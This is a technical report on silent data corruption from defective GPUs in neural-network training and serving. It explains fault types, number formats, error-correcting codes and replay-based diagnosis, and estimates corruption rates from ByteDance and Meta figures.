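# Hardware faults and data corruption in neural networks: failure mode and effects analysis and reliability models

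## What can go wrong in the hardware that runs a neural network?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal. It affects neural networks because they run as very long series of multiplications and additions on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, and almost none of the intermediate numbers has a known correct value to compare it with. A computation will therefore usually continue after an error. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) reject software engineers' usual assumption that chips compute correctly throughout their lives, or at least that a hardware error stops the program at once. They estimate from Google's data centres that about one compute chip in a thousand can corrupt data silently.

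Reliability engineers have two kinds of tools that may help. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table to list how each part of a system can fail, what would happen as a result and what would detect the failure. A software reliability model uses statistics on a program's past failures to estimate how often it will fail in future. To apply either to a neural network, engineers first need to know how chips fail and which numbers the chips hold when they do.

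### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of the error.

Suppose one multiplier in a GPU has a broken connection, which is a fault. When the multiplier receives two numbers whose product depends on that connection, it returns a wrong product, and an activation (one of the intermediate numbers that a network computes from its input) comes out too large. The wrong activation is an error. If it changes the output, so that a user who asks for the capital of Australia reads "Sydney", that is a failure. The wrong product is only an error in the network as a whole, but the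 engineer who designed the multiplier would call it a failure of the multiplier. One component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system around it.

A fault often causes no failure, because it stays dormant until some input or condition activates it, and many errors never reach the output. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor at Facebook with one core that always computed the integer part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly computed the integer part of 1.1 to the power 52 as 142. In production, this defect had produced a size of zero for files that were not empty, so a decompression program skipped them and they went missing from a database.

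### Transient, permanent and intermittent faults

A transient fault occurs once and leaves no defect, so running the same computation again will normally give the right answer. High-energy neutrons from cosmic radiation cause some of these faults when they strike the silicon, free electric charge and change a stored bit. *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021) lists noise in the power supply as another cause. When many circuits on a chip switch at the same moment, the voltage dips, and a circuit that is fast enough at the normal voltage may deliver its result late or wrong.

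A permanent fault is always present. The simplest kind is a stuck-at fault, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. It can cause an error only when that point should have the other value, so a chip with a permanent fault can still compute correctly for most inputs.

Many permanent faults date from manufacture. Factories test their chips, but Mitra and colleagues explain that testing a chip for more than several minutes is often considered impractical, while the workload tests that could expose a subtle defect may take hours. A defective chip that passes is called a test escape. Some test escapes compute wrongly from the first day, and others have a weak spot that fails later, which is called an early-life failure. (Design bugs are separate because they come from the design, not from the making of a particular chip.) Chips also wear with use. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi,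 Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists several mechanisms, including electromigration, in which current gradually displaces metal atoms in the wiring, and bias temperature instability, in which sustained voltage and heat shift the point at which a transistor switches.

It is still unclear how many of these faults come from wear. Mitra and colleagues usually see early-life failures well before the end of a chip's expected life, and do not regard end-of-life ageing as the likely cause. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and attributed the corruption to cumulative degradation. The vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had altered the resistance of the circuits. Both accounts describe chips that deteriorated in service while still fairly new, so they conflict less than they seem to. The physical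 evidence is also limited. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to vendors for diagnosis, and the vendors could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those.

An intermittent fault recurs under some conditions and not under others. The typical cause is marginal timing. At 1.5 billion clock cycles per second, a signal has about two thirds of a nanosecond to cross its stretch of circuit before the next stage records it. A slightly defective wire or transistor slows the signal. It still arrives in time under favourable conditions, but a change in temperature, workload or power supply can make it late, and the next stage then records the old value. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) names these three conditions. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times with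 identical settings on a GPU that had already corrupted data, and one run diverged from the others.

Papers use these terms differently. Tyagi and colleagues count intermittent faults as permanent because the defect remains in the silicon, and Lei and colleagues likewise write of "permanent SDCs" that recur on the same device but at unpredictable moments. Avizienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for any fault that is hard to reproduce, including transient faults and elusive software bugs. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense of "intermittent", which covers most of what Lei and colleagues observed.

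### What can follow from a fault

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible outcomes of a hardware fault, taken from the Open Compute Project, an industry body. The fault may be benign, meaning it does not change the output. A protection mechanism may detect the error and correct it. It may also detect an error it cannot correct, which engineers call a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), and the program then normally stops. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption. A fault can also cause two outcomes that are not on the list: a crash, in which the program ends abnormally, and a hang, in which it never finishes.

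An error is masked if it disappears on its way to the output. This can happen without any safeguard, because the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it or never use it at all. In neural networks, a common operation also masks some errors by replacing every negative number with zero, so that −0.4 and −0.6 give the same result, and rounding removes many small differences. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested produced deviations below 0.001, which later operations can easily mask.

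Tung and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. When faults were not masked, they counted about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 hangs or detected errors. Hardware alarms therefore miss many faults, although the ratio applies to those programs and the faults they could reach, and does not predict what will happen in a cluster.

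A fault's category also depends on when the fault is observed. Zheng and colleagues traced one crash to a value that the chip had silently corrupted and an earlier operation had passed on. The program stopped only later, at a line of code that was correct.

### The parts of a transformer and of a training step

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The models trained on faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) use vectors of 4,096 numbers. The network's weights are the numbers it learned in training and applies to every input, and its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input.

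Each token's vector x passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two terms to it:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + FFN(Norm(x))

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to it becomes part of the input to all later layers. Norm stands for normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. Three weight matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query q by another token's key k, entry by entry, and summing the products gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. The softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and attention then averages the values v in those proportions. For a token i, with d the length of the key, that is

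output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

Another matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. The feed-forward network (FFN) multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Most of the work is therefore matrix multiplication; Lei and colleagues count six matrix products in the attention block and two main ones in the FFN. After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the program uses to choose the next token. While generating text, the program keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them.

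Training repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, the network predicts tokens in a batch of text, and the program computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimizer then moves each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. It also stores data between steps, called the optimizer state. In the widely used Adam method, this state consists of two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

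Large training runs divide the data among data-parallel workers. Each worker is a GPU or group of GPUs with its own copy of the model, and at every step the workers average their gradients and apply the same update. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state, so that training can resume after an interruption.

A training step uses an activation and then discards it, as Tyagi and colleagues point out, whereas an error in a weight's gradient goes into the model itself and remains after the step ends. Averaging gradients across workers can also spread the error to all of them, and the next checkpoint saves it.

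### How bfloat16 represents a number

Training jobs typically do most of this arithmetic in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and seven give the mantissa. With s, e and m for the three fields read as whole numbers, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

The exponent thus sets the scale, as a power of two, and the mantissa places the number between that power and the next. Engineers count the bits from the right, starting at 0. The number 3.140625, which is as close as bfloat16 comes to π, looks like this:

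| Field | Bit positions | Stored bits | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 15 | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 14 to 7 | 10000000 (128) | 2^(128 − 127) = 2 |
| Mantissa | 6 to 0 | 1001001 (73) | 1 + 73/128 = 1.5703125 |

The next larger number in the format is 3.15625, so the precision is low. The range is wide, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The formula holds for exponent fields from 1 to 254. An exponent field of 0 represents zero and extremely small numbers, and 255 represents infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.

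The studies also often use FP32 and FP16. FP32 has eight exponent bits, like bfloat16, but 23 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range far more precisely. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and its largest value is 65,504. In a training job, the GPU's special units for matrix products, called tensor cores, multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in FP32.

### Where corruption can enter

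Training data and checkpoints are stored on disks. Storage systems commonly use error-correcting codes and other integrity checks, and *TrainSDC* (2026) excludes persistent storage failures partly because they are easier to detect. These checks compare what the disk returns with what the program wrote, so they do not detect weights that were already wrong when the checkpoint was saved.

The data move from disk to the GPU's main memory, a form of DRAM. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to renew it, usually every 64 milliseconds according to Kundu and colleagues. A cell that leaks too fast loses its bit before the charge is renewed. Particle strikes can also change bits. Error-correcting code (ECC) is meant to handle both kinds of error.

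The simplest relative of ECC is the parity bit, one extra bit that makes the number of ones in a word even. A single wrong bit makes the count odd, which reveals an error but not its position. A Hamming code finds the position with several parity bits over overlapping groups. To store the four data bits 1011, the code places them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and puts parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The first parity bit covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the first check passes and the other two fail, and the sum of the failing parity bits' positions, 2 + 4, gives the position of the wrong bit. A common arrangement in computer memory protects 64 data bits with eight check bits, enough to correct any one wrong bit and detect any two. If three or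 more bits are wrong, the code may miss the error or change a bit that was correct.

Before reaching the arithmetic units, the numbers pass through caches and registers, which are small, fast memories on the chip. ECC often covers these memories too. It may not cover the surrounding circuits that track what a cache holds and fetch what is missing, and it does not cover the control logic that assigns work to the arithmetic units. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, a fault in control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75% of the output of the processor block containing it.

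Faults can also occur in arithmetic, where memory ECC does not detect them. ECC checks only whether a word has changed between being written and being read. A multiplier's product is a new value with no check bits yet. If the product is wrong, the memory computes check bits for the wrong value and detects no error when it is read back.

Some arithmetic units have built-in checks, such as the residue check, which divides the inputs and the result by a small number and compares the remainders. Dixit and colleagues illustrate silent corruption with a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5. When the divisor is 3, the inputs leave remainders of 2 and 0, whose product is 0, but 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the check would catch the error. It would miss an incorrect result of 9, which leaves a remainder of 0. Such checks are far from universal, and arithmetic units differ in how they fail.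 Zheng and colleagues tested matrix products on four defective GPUs in several number formats. All four computed correctly in bfloat16 and FP16, but each failed in FP32 or FP64. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision units are larger and so have more places where a defect can occur, which is plausible, although four GPUs is a small sample.

Finally, GPUs exchange activations and gradients over network links. Parity checks or error-correcting codes protect these transfers in the cluster that Ma and colleagues used, but they don't cover the additions a processor performs to average the gradients.

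Evidence from production fits this account. Zheng and colleagues report that ECC covers the memory in ByteDance's machines and that memory was not the source of their incidents. They compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption. Clock frequencies, temperature limits and hardware error reports also looked normal.

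## How do these faults differ from ordinary software failures?

Hardware monitoring often misses a defective GPU, so engineers usually learn of the fault when a program crashes or the training loss suddenly rises (a loss spike). Software bugs also cause both symptoms, and because hardware faults are rare, engineers tend to suspect the code first. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for a software cause and considered the hardware only after every software explanation had failed.

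### Bugs and defects compared

A software bug is a mistake in a program's design, so every machine that runs the program has it, and a corrected version removes it everywhere. A hardware defect is normally limited to one device. New code cannot repair a slow wire, so operators have to take the device out of service.

| | Typical software bug | Typical hardware defect |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mistake in the program's design | Flaw or wear in one chip |
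| Extent | Every copy of the program | One device |
| Same job again on the same machine | Fails in the same way | May fail, fail differently or succeed |
| Same job on another machine | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Remedy | Correct the code | Remove the device |

Transient faults fit neither column, since they leave nothing to correct or remove.

The third row may surprise people who expect a broken machine to fail consistently. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix product 920,000 times on a GPU that had previously corrupted it, and saw three different wrong results. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity.

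### Bugs that do not repeat and defects that do

Some software bugs are as erratic as hardware faults. In *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016) use the name Bohrbugs for bugs that are easy to reproduce and Mandelbugs for those that lead to hard-to-reproduce failures. Testing works well against Bohrbugs but considerably less well against Mandelbugs. One reason Mandelbugs are hard to reproduce, according to *Fighting Bugs* (Grottke and Trivedi, 2007), is that a program may pass through several wrong states between the bug taking effect and the program failing, so repeating the last few steps before the failure may not bring it back.

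Timing is another common reason that software bugs are hard to reproduce. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events happens first, and the order can change from run to run. Attaching a debugger slows the program, which may also change the order. A bug that disappears or changes when someone tries to observe it is a Heisenbug.

Bronson (2026), in *Core dump epidemiology*, describes an OpenAI investigation into crashes that had two causes at the same time, a race condition and a defective machine. The crashing program, a search service that supplies data to ChatGPT, runs on ordinary processors and is not a neural network, but the diagnostic problem is the same. Some crashes occurred when the program jumped to memory address zero. In others, the register that marks the program's current place in its working memory was off by eight bytes, which normal code could hardly cause.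 The engineers assumed all the crashes had one cause, and they ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

They made progress only when they ran a script over every crash record from the previous year. The eight-byte crashes all came from one region, began on a clear date and were traced to a single physical machine. The jumps to address zero came from many places and were caused by an 18-year-old race condition in libunwind, a widely used open-source library. When a program handles an exception (an interruption of its normal flow), libunwind restores the processor's registers from a copy in memory. It released that memory one instruction too early, so a signal from the operating system could overwrite the copy before libunwind had finished using it.

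Bronson estimates that the gap lasted about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The service received a signal every 10⁻² seconds of computing time, so the chance of a failure at each exception was about

10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.

An overloaded machine could produce 10⁴ exceptions per second, which gives one crash every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours. The bug was old, but its effects became visible only recently, after the load increased and a change made the service's signal handler use more memory.

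Trying to reproduce the failures would not have distinguished the two faults, because the race condition caused a failure once in a hundred million attempts and the defective machine never repeated its error in several weeks of stress tests. The useful evidence was where and when the crashes occurred.

A hardware fault can resemble a software bug when the mistake is in the chip's design, because every copy of the chip then has the fault and the manufacturer may be able to patch it. RocksDB (2026), an open-source database project, describes a test that checks whether randomly generated identifiers are unique. The test had passed for four years and then failed twice in two months. After the first failure, the engineer thought a random processor error was a possible explanation. However, both failures had happened on the same new type of processor, in different data centres, and with enough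 parallel work the test failed quickly on every machine of that type. An instruction that should deliver random numbers was returning zero far too often while reporting success. AMD confirmed the flaw in its "Zen 5" processors and planned to correct it with new microcode, an updatable layer of instructions inside the chip.

Restarting, a common remedy for software trouble, can also make a hardware fault seem fixed. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU after a diagnostic tool reported a memory fault. The GPU then passed every offline test, but a month later it corrupted data again and the tool reported the same fault.

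### Why neural networks blur the line

Most ordinary programs have some possible outputs that would be plainly wrong. At Facebook, a size of zero for a nonempty file had to be an error, which helped engineers trace missing files to one processor core. Most of a language model's output can't be checked this way. A request for a poem has no single correct reply, and a model on healthy hardware will sometimes name the wrong capital of Australia, so one wrong answer is very weak evidence of a hardware fault.

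Engineers can compare average quality instead, but averages are noisy. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a fault that lowers accuracy by one point would be hard to notice in a single test.

Errors also degrade a network gradually. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training job's tensors (the arrays of numbers it computes with), by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. At first, the loss differed by less than 5% from an unaltered run's, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On defective GPUs, the first wrong tensor value appeared well before the loss changed. By the time engineers see a spike, they can't tell from the loss which earlier steps were sound. A spike can also come from numerical instability on healthy hardware.

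A neural network's arithmetic has an exact specification, so each intermediate number has one correct bit pattern for given weights, inputs and order of operations. Engineers do not know this pattern in advance, but they can obtain it by running the same computation on a second machine.

### The 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance

The most detailed evidence on how such faults look in practice comes from 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues took from ByteDance's production clusters. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

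One of those jobs stopped with a shape mismatch, an error that normally means a programmer has combined arrays of different sizes. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only some of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. The program counts how many tokens each expert will receive and reserves memory for them. A separate operation, called a scatter, then marks each token's expert in a table. With four tokens and two experts, the program might reserve two places for each expert. If the GPU leaves out one mark, only three tokens arrive for the four places, and the program stops. In this job, the GPU had corrupted the scatter, and the program stopped a few lines later, in correct code.

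In a related crash, the GPU ran an operation that should bring each token's number within the size of the vocabulary, but it returned a number outside that range. The program then failed when it tried to look up a vector that did not exist. Both crashes would lead a developer to look for a mistake in the indexing code.

Another job kept running, but its loss spiked. Engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint on the same cluster until they had ten runs. Runs 1 and 2 spiked in a similar way, which would fit a software bug. Runs 3 and 4 showed nothing unusual, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 then spiked at different steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that a coding error would typically cause failures at a consistent point. A race condition might not, so the pattern alone could not rule out a bug. The team took the affected machines offline to confirm that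 a GPU was defective.

The errors depended heavily on what the GPU was computing. No single kernel (a GPU program for one operation) accounted for most of the first errors. Matrix multiplication and a mixture-of-experts kernel each accounted for about 17%, or four GPUs. Attention accounted for 13%, and the rest involved operations such as normalization and averaging.

The researchers also repeated matrix products on three of the GPUs while varying the inputs between about −10 and 10. In FP32, two GPUs gave wrong results across the whole range and the third only within certain bands. In FP64, which uses twice as many bits, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Lei and colleagues also found that errors depended on the input values when they rescaled the inputs of a matrix product that had gone wrong. This dependence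 is consistent with a defect at one point in a circuit and helps explain why synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

The faults came to light throughout the devices' lives:

| When the first corruption appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Burn-in (heavy test use before deployment) | 25% |
| First two months of service | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

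Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence of gradual degradation, but the dates only show when errors were first detected. A GPU may have had a rare defect from the start that no earlier job triggered. Their case is stronger because the error rate typically rose once a GPU had begun to fail, and because the vendor's analysis also pointed to wear. Either way, a test before deployment would have caught only a quarter of the cases.

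The researchers then added code that recorded intermediate results to observe the errors more closely. Under this heavy instrumentation, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred before, probably because the extra work changed the timing of operations on the chip. The faults thus behaved like Heisenbugs, and engineers who relied on detailed logging might have concluded that a defective GPU was sound.

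### How replay separates a hardware fault from a bug

Replay means running the same computation again with identical inputs and comparing the results bit by bit. To find out whether a GPU or the code is at fault, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. They restore a checkpoint from shortly before the crash or spike.
2. They repeat the same training steps, with the same code, data and random choices, on the suspect GPU and on a healthy one of the same type.
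3. They compare the outputs of the two GPUs.
4. If the trouble recurs and the outputs match, the cause is something both GPUs share, such as the code, the data or the model. If the outputs differ, the suspect GPU is probably defective.

A single replay without errors is only weak evidence that a GPU is sound. Among the GPUs confirmed to be faulty, the share of replays that produced a wrong tensor ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If a fault appears in 1% of replays, engineers need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the rarest fault, they would need about 300 million.

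The method also requires healthy GPUs to produce identical bits every time. By default they do not, mainly because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Both results follow the rules of the format. The same effect occurs in FP32, with much smaller differences.

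Several things can change the order of additions during training. Within a GPU, thousands of threads may add numbers to the same total in whatever order they finish. Between GPUs, the way the communication software combines gradients depends on the state of the network, so a failed network card can change the order for the whole job. The training software also divides and merges operations differently depending on the number of GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues compared healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs, the difference in loss was larger than the one a faulty GPU had caused. Engineers who rerun a large job on a small cluster and compare only the loss could therefore blame a healthy GPU.

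ByteDance removes these differences by making training deterministic. The program still makes random choices, such as the order of the data, but it repeats the same sequence each time. Engineers switch off the automatic tuning that selects different kernels, force additions into a fixed order, and fix the method and number of channels used for communication. They also had to rewrite some kernels, including those that send tokens to experts. They keep these settings on during normal training so that a replay can reproduce the original conditions. Step times changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. Those figures exclude the work of rewriting the kernels, which may be a larger obstacle for a company with fewer engineers.

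### From the cluster to the device

Determinism makes it possible to compare tensors, but a large job produces far too many to compare them all. In ByteDance's tests, computing a checksum after every kernel added 684% to the running time. Checking only the data that GPUs send one another added 4.3%, but could not show which kernel had failed. SDCHunter, Zheng and colleagues' diagnostic system, therefore searches in two phases.

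The first phase starts after an alarm, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. Large models are often too big for one GPU, so each data-parallel group divides the model's layers among successive pipeline stages. SDCHunter splits these groups into two halves and gives both the same data. It computes a hash of the results each stage passes to the next, a short number that will almost certainly change if any of the values do. If the hashes disagree and there is no majority, a third copy on spare healthy machines shows which group is wrong. Engineers then remove that group's machines and resume training from the latest verified checkpoint. The replay takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job is running again within an hour.

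The second phase happens offline, so training can continue in the meantime. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong, and SDCHunter compares their tensors layer by layer. The first tensor that differs identifies the kernel that produced it and the GPU that ran the kernel. To confirm the diagnosis, engineers run the vendor's hardware tools. If the GPU passes, they repeat the recorded computation intensively until the error returns. This phase also takes under an hour, whereas the same diagnosis took several days before SDCHunter.

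On clusters of 128 and 512 GPUs, with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters, the system slowed training by 1.1 to 3.9%, compared with 71 to 591% for hashing every tensor. Zheng and colleagues also estimated the computation needed for the usual method, replaying the job until the loss visibly changes. If a fault changes the loss in 1% of cases, finding the faulty GPU takes as much computation as 2.9% of the full training run. If it does so in 0.01% of cases, finding the GPU takes as much as about 2.9 full training runs.

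Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents in production, which they elsewhere describe as 40 defective GPUs. They say it covered 100% of confirmed cases, but this figure is less informative than it looks because SDCHunter itself had found those cases. When the researchers injected errors, it detected 91% of them, after three steps on average. SDCHunter needs at least one healthy copy for comparison. It starts only when something looks wrong, so corruption without visible symptoms would not trigger a search.

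### Software that looks like faulty hardware

A software bug, like a hardware fault, can make two runs of the same computation give different results. Lei and colleagues at ByteDance run a detector called AEGIS, which among other checks compares values that training computes twice. One of its alarms came from a bug in the training software. The software had read invalid input data, which caused a kernel to write outside its own area of memory, and the two computations then gave different results. This incident suggests that Zheng and colleagues, elsewhere at ByteDance, make too strong a claim when they write that any difference between a GPU's replay and the healthy reference can be "definitively attributed to a hardware fault".

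A mismatch means that something other than the recorded inputs affected the result. The cause could be a defective chip or a software bug, such as a stray write. Engineers can distinguish the two by checking whether the problem stays with one device. All the hardware incidents that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPUs, whereas a bug should eventually appear on others.

In deployed models, a software error may produce the same symptoms as a hardware fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that reduced the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was a faulty configuration on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips), which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with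 obvious syntax errors. A flipped bit in a token's score could plausibly have the same effect.

Another bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the servers shared traffic. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. A few defective machines could produce the same pattern.

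The hardest bug to find was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Numbers such as 3.139 and 3.145 are equal after rounding to bfloat16 but different in FP32, so operations at different precisions could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. When its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a deeper bug. The fast method the program used to find the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

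This bug had almost every symptom of an intermittent hardware fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before and after, and with whether debugging tools were on. A short program reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors because the compiler produced different instructions for TPUs, not because the chip was faulty. A replay should therefore compare a suspect device with another of the same type running the same compiled program.

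Anthropic's standard evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. User reports helped Anthropic's engineers pinpoint the bugs, although the reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints at first.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding system, Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) traced answers that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in how the program restricted the choice of tokens. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. Tibo doesn't explain the difference, which could have come from corrupted arithmetic or from different software on the older chips.

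## How often do these faults occur?

Google and Meta (then Facebook) published the first large reports of silently defective processors in 2021, and Alibaba followed in 2023. These reports covered ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and the companies were mainly looking for defective devices. Mitra and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that are defective, at about one chip in a thousand. An operator can use that figure to decide how much to test, but one defective chip may corrupt data every minute and another once a month. To estimate how often corruption will affect a training job, engineers need a count of corruption events and the number of hours the devices ran.

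They usually express the result in FIT, or failures in time, which is the expected number of events per billion device-hours:

FIT = events / device-hours × 10⁹

A rate of 1,000 FIT means one event per million device-hours, or about one every 114 years for a single device. A cluster of 10,000 such devices would have one about every four days.

### Silent corruption in training clusters

The most useful count comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues ran their detector AEGIS on training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents led to a visible training failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss. The rate is

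18 / 35,000,000 × 10⁹ ≈ 514 FIT per GPU.

Eighteen incidents is a small count, and another period of the same length would probably give a different one. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the average number per period is 10.7 to 28.4. A count of 18 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if the average were 10.7, and a count of 18 or fewer would be equally rare if it were 28.4. Dividing both averages by 35 million hours gives an interval of 305 to 813 FIT.

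For 10,000 GPUs, 514 FIT means one incident every 194 hours, or about eight days. The interval runs from about five days to two weeks. These figures apply to a fleet, not to a typical GPU, because 13 devices produced all the incidents.

Meta's training of Llama 3 provides a second count. Tyagi and colleagues cite six unplanned interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. Six interruptions in 20.7 million GPU-hours (16,000 × 54 × 24) is a rate of 289 FIT, with an interval of 106 to 630. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures as one failure every 2.78 hours, with about 1.4% of failures due to silent corruption. That rate gives 466 failures in 54 days, of which 1.4% is 6.5, so the two accounts agree apart from rounding.

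| What was counted | Events | GPU-hours | FIT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents found by AEGIS | 18 | 35 million | 514 | 305–813 |
| Distinct faulty GPUs found by AEGIS | 13 | 35 million | 371 | 198–635 |
| AEGIS incidents with a visible failure | 3 | 35 million | 86 | 18–250 |
| Llama 3 interruptions attributed to SDC | 6 | 20.7 million | 289 | 106–630 |

The intervals for AEGIS and Llama 3 overlap, but the two rates are not strictly comparable. Meta counted only incidents that visibly interrupted its run, whereas most of the incidents at ByteDance interrupted nothing. At the AEGIS rate, Meta's run would have had about 11 incidents, fewer than two of them visible, but it had six visible ones. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance, or to different hardware and testing before deployment. ByteDance may also have had fewer visible failures because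 it removed faulty GPUs once AEGIS had found them.

Google estimates one event every week or two for its Gemini models, according to Tyagi and colleagues. This can't be converted to a rate per chip without knowing the number of chips. At ByteDance's rate of 514 FIT, a cluster would need between about 5,800 and 11,600 chips to have an event that often. If Google trained on more chips than that, its rate per chip was lower than ByteDance's. Google also uses its own TPUs, which may fail differently from GPUs.

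### What the counts miss and what they mix

AEGIS covers the main operations of a transformer but not every operation in a training job. The researchers also looked for missed faults by repeating whole training tasks and examining unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a computation that AEGIS does not protect. These searches could also have missed rare faults.

To keep the slowdown at 0.86%, Lei and colleagues ran the checksum tests on only a sample of operations, which also limited what they could detect. These tests and the warnings based on them detected six of the 18 incidents. The other 12 were found by comparing values that training computes twice anyway. Another GPU set off six warnings within a month, but the existing offline tools could not reproduce its fault. The true rate of corruption in this fleet was therefore probably higher than 514 FIT.

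The count also includes five repeat incidents, since 13 GPUs produced all 18. The rate of 371 FIT, which counts each device once, is better suited to estimating how many GPUs to replace. The higher rate is better suited to estimating how many times a job must return to an earlier checkpoint. The Poisson interval is somewhat too narrow because the repeats were not independent of earlier incidents and the rate fell during the deployment as ByteDance removed faulty devices.

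ByteDance had screened all these GPUs with stress tests before admitting them to the training cluster. Lei and colleagues later ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and found faults in only two. An earlier ByteDance study had reported a detection rate of about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the screening, which had already removed the GPUs that such tests can identify. An operator who skips the screening should therefore expect more than 514 FIT.

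Some of the AEGIS incidents may be among the 40 that Zheng and colleagues handled with SDCHunter, because both groups worked at ByteDance and have six authors in common. The two counts therefore can't simply be added. Zheng and colleagues also don't report total GPU-hours for their 40 incidents.

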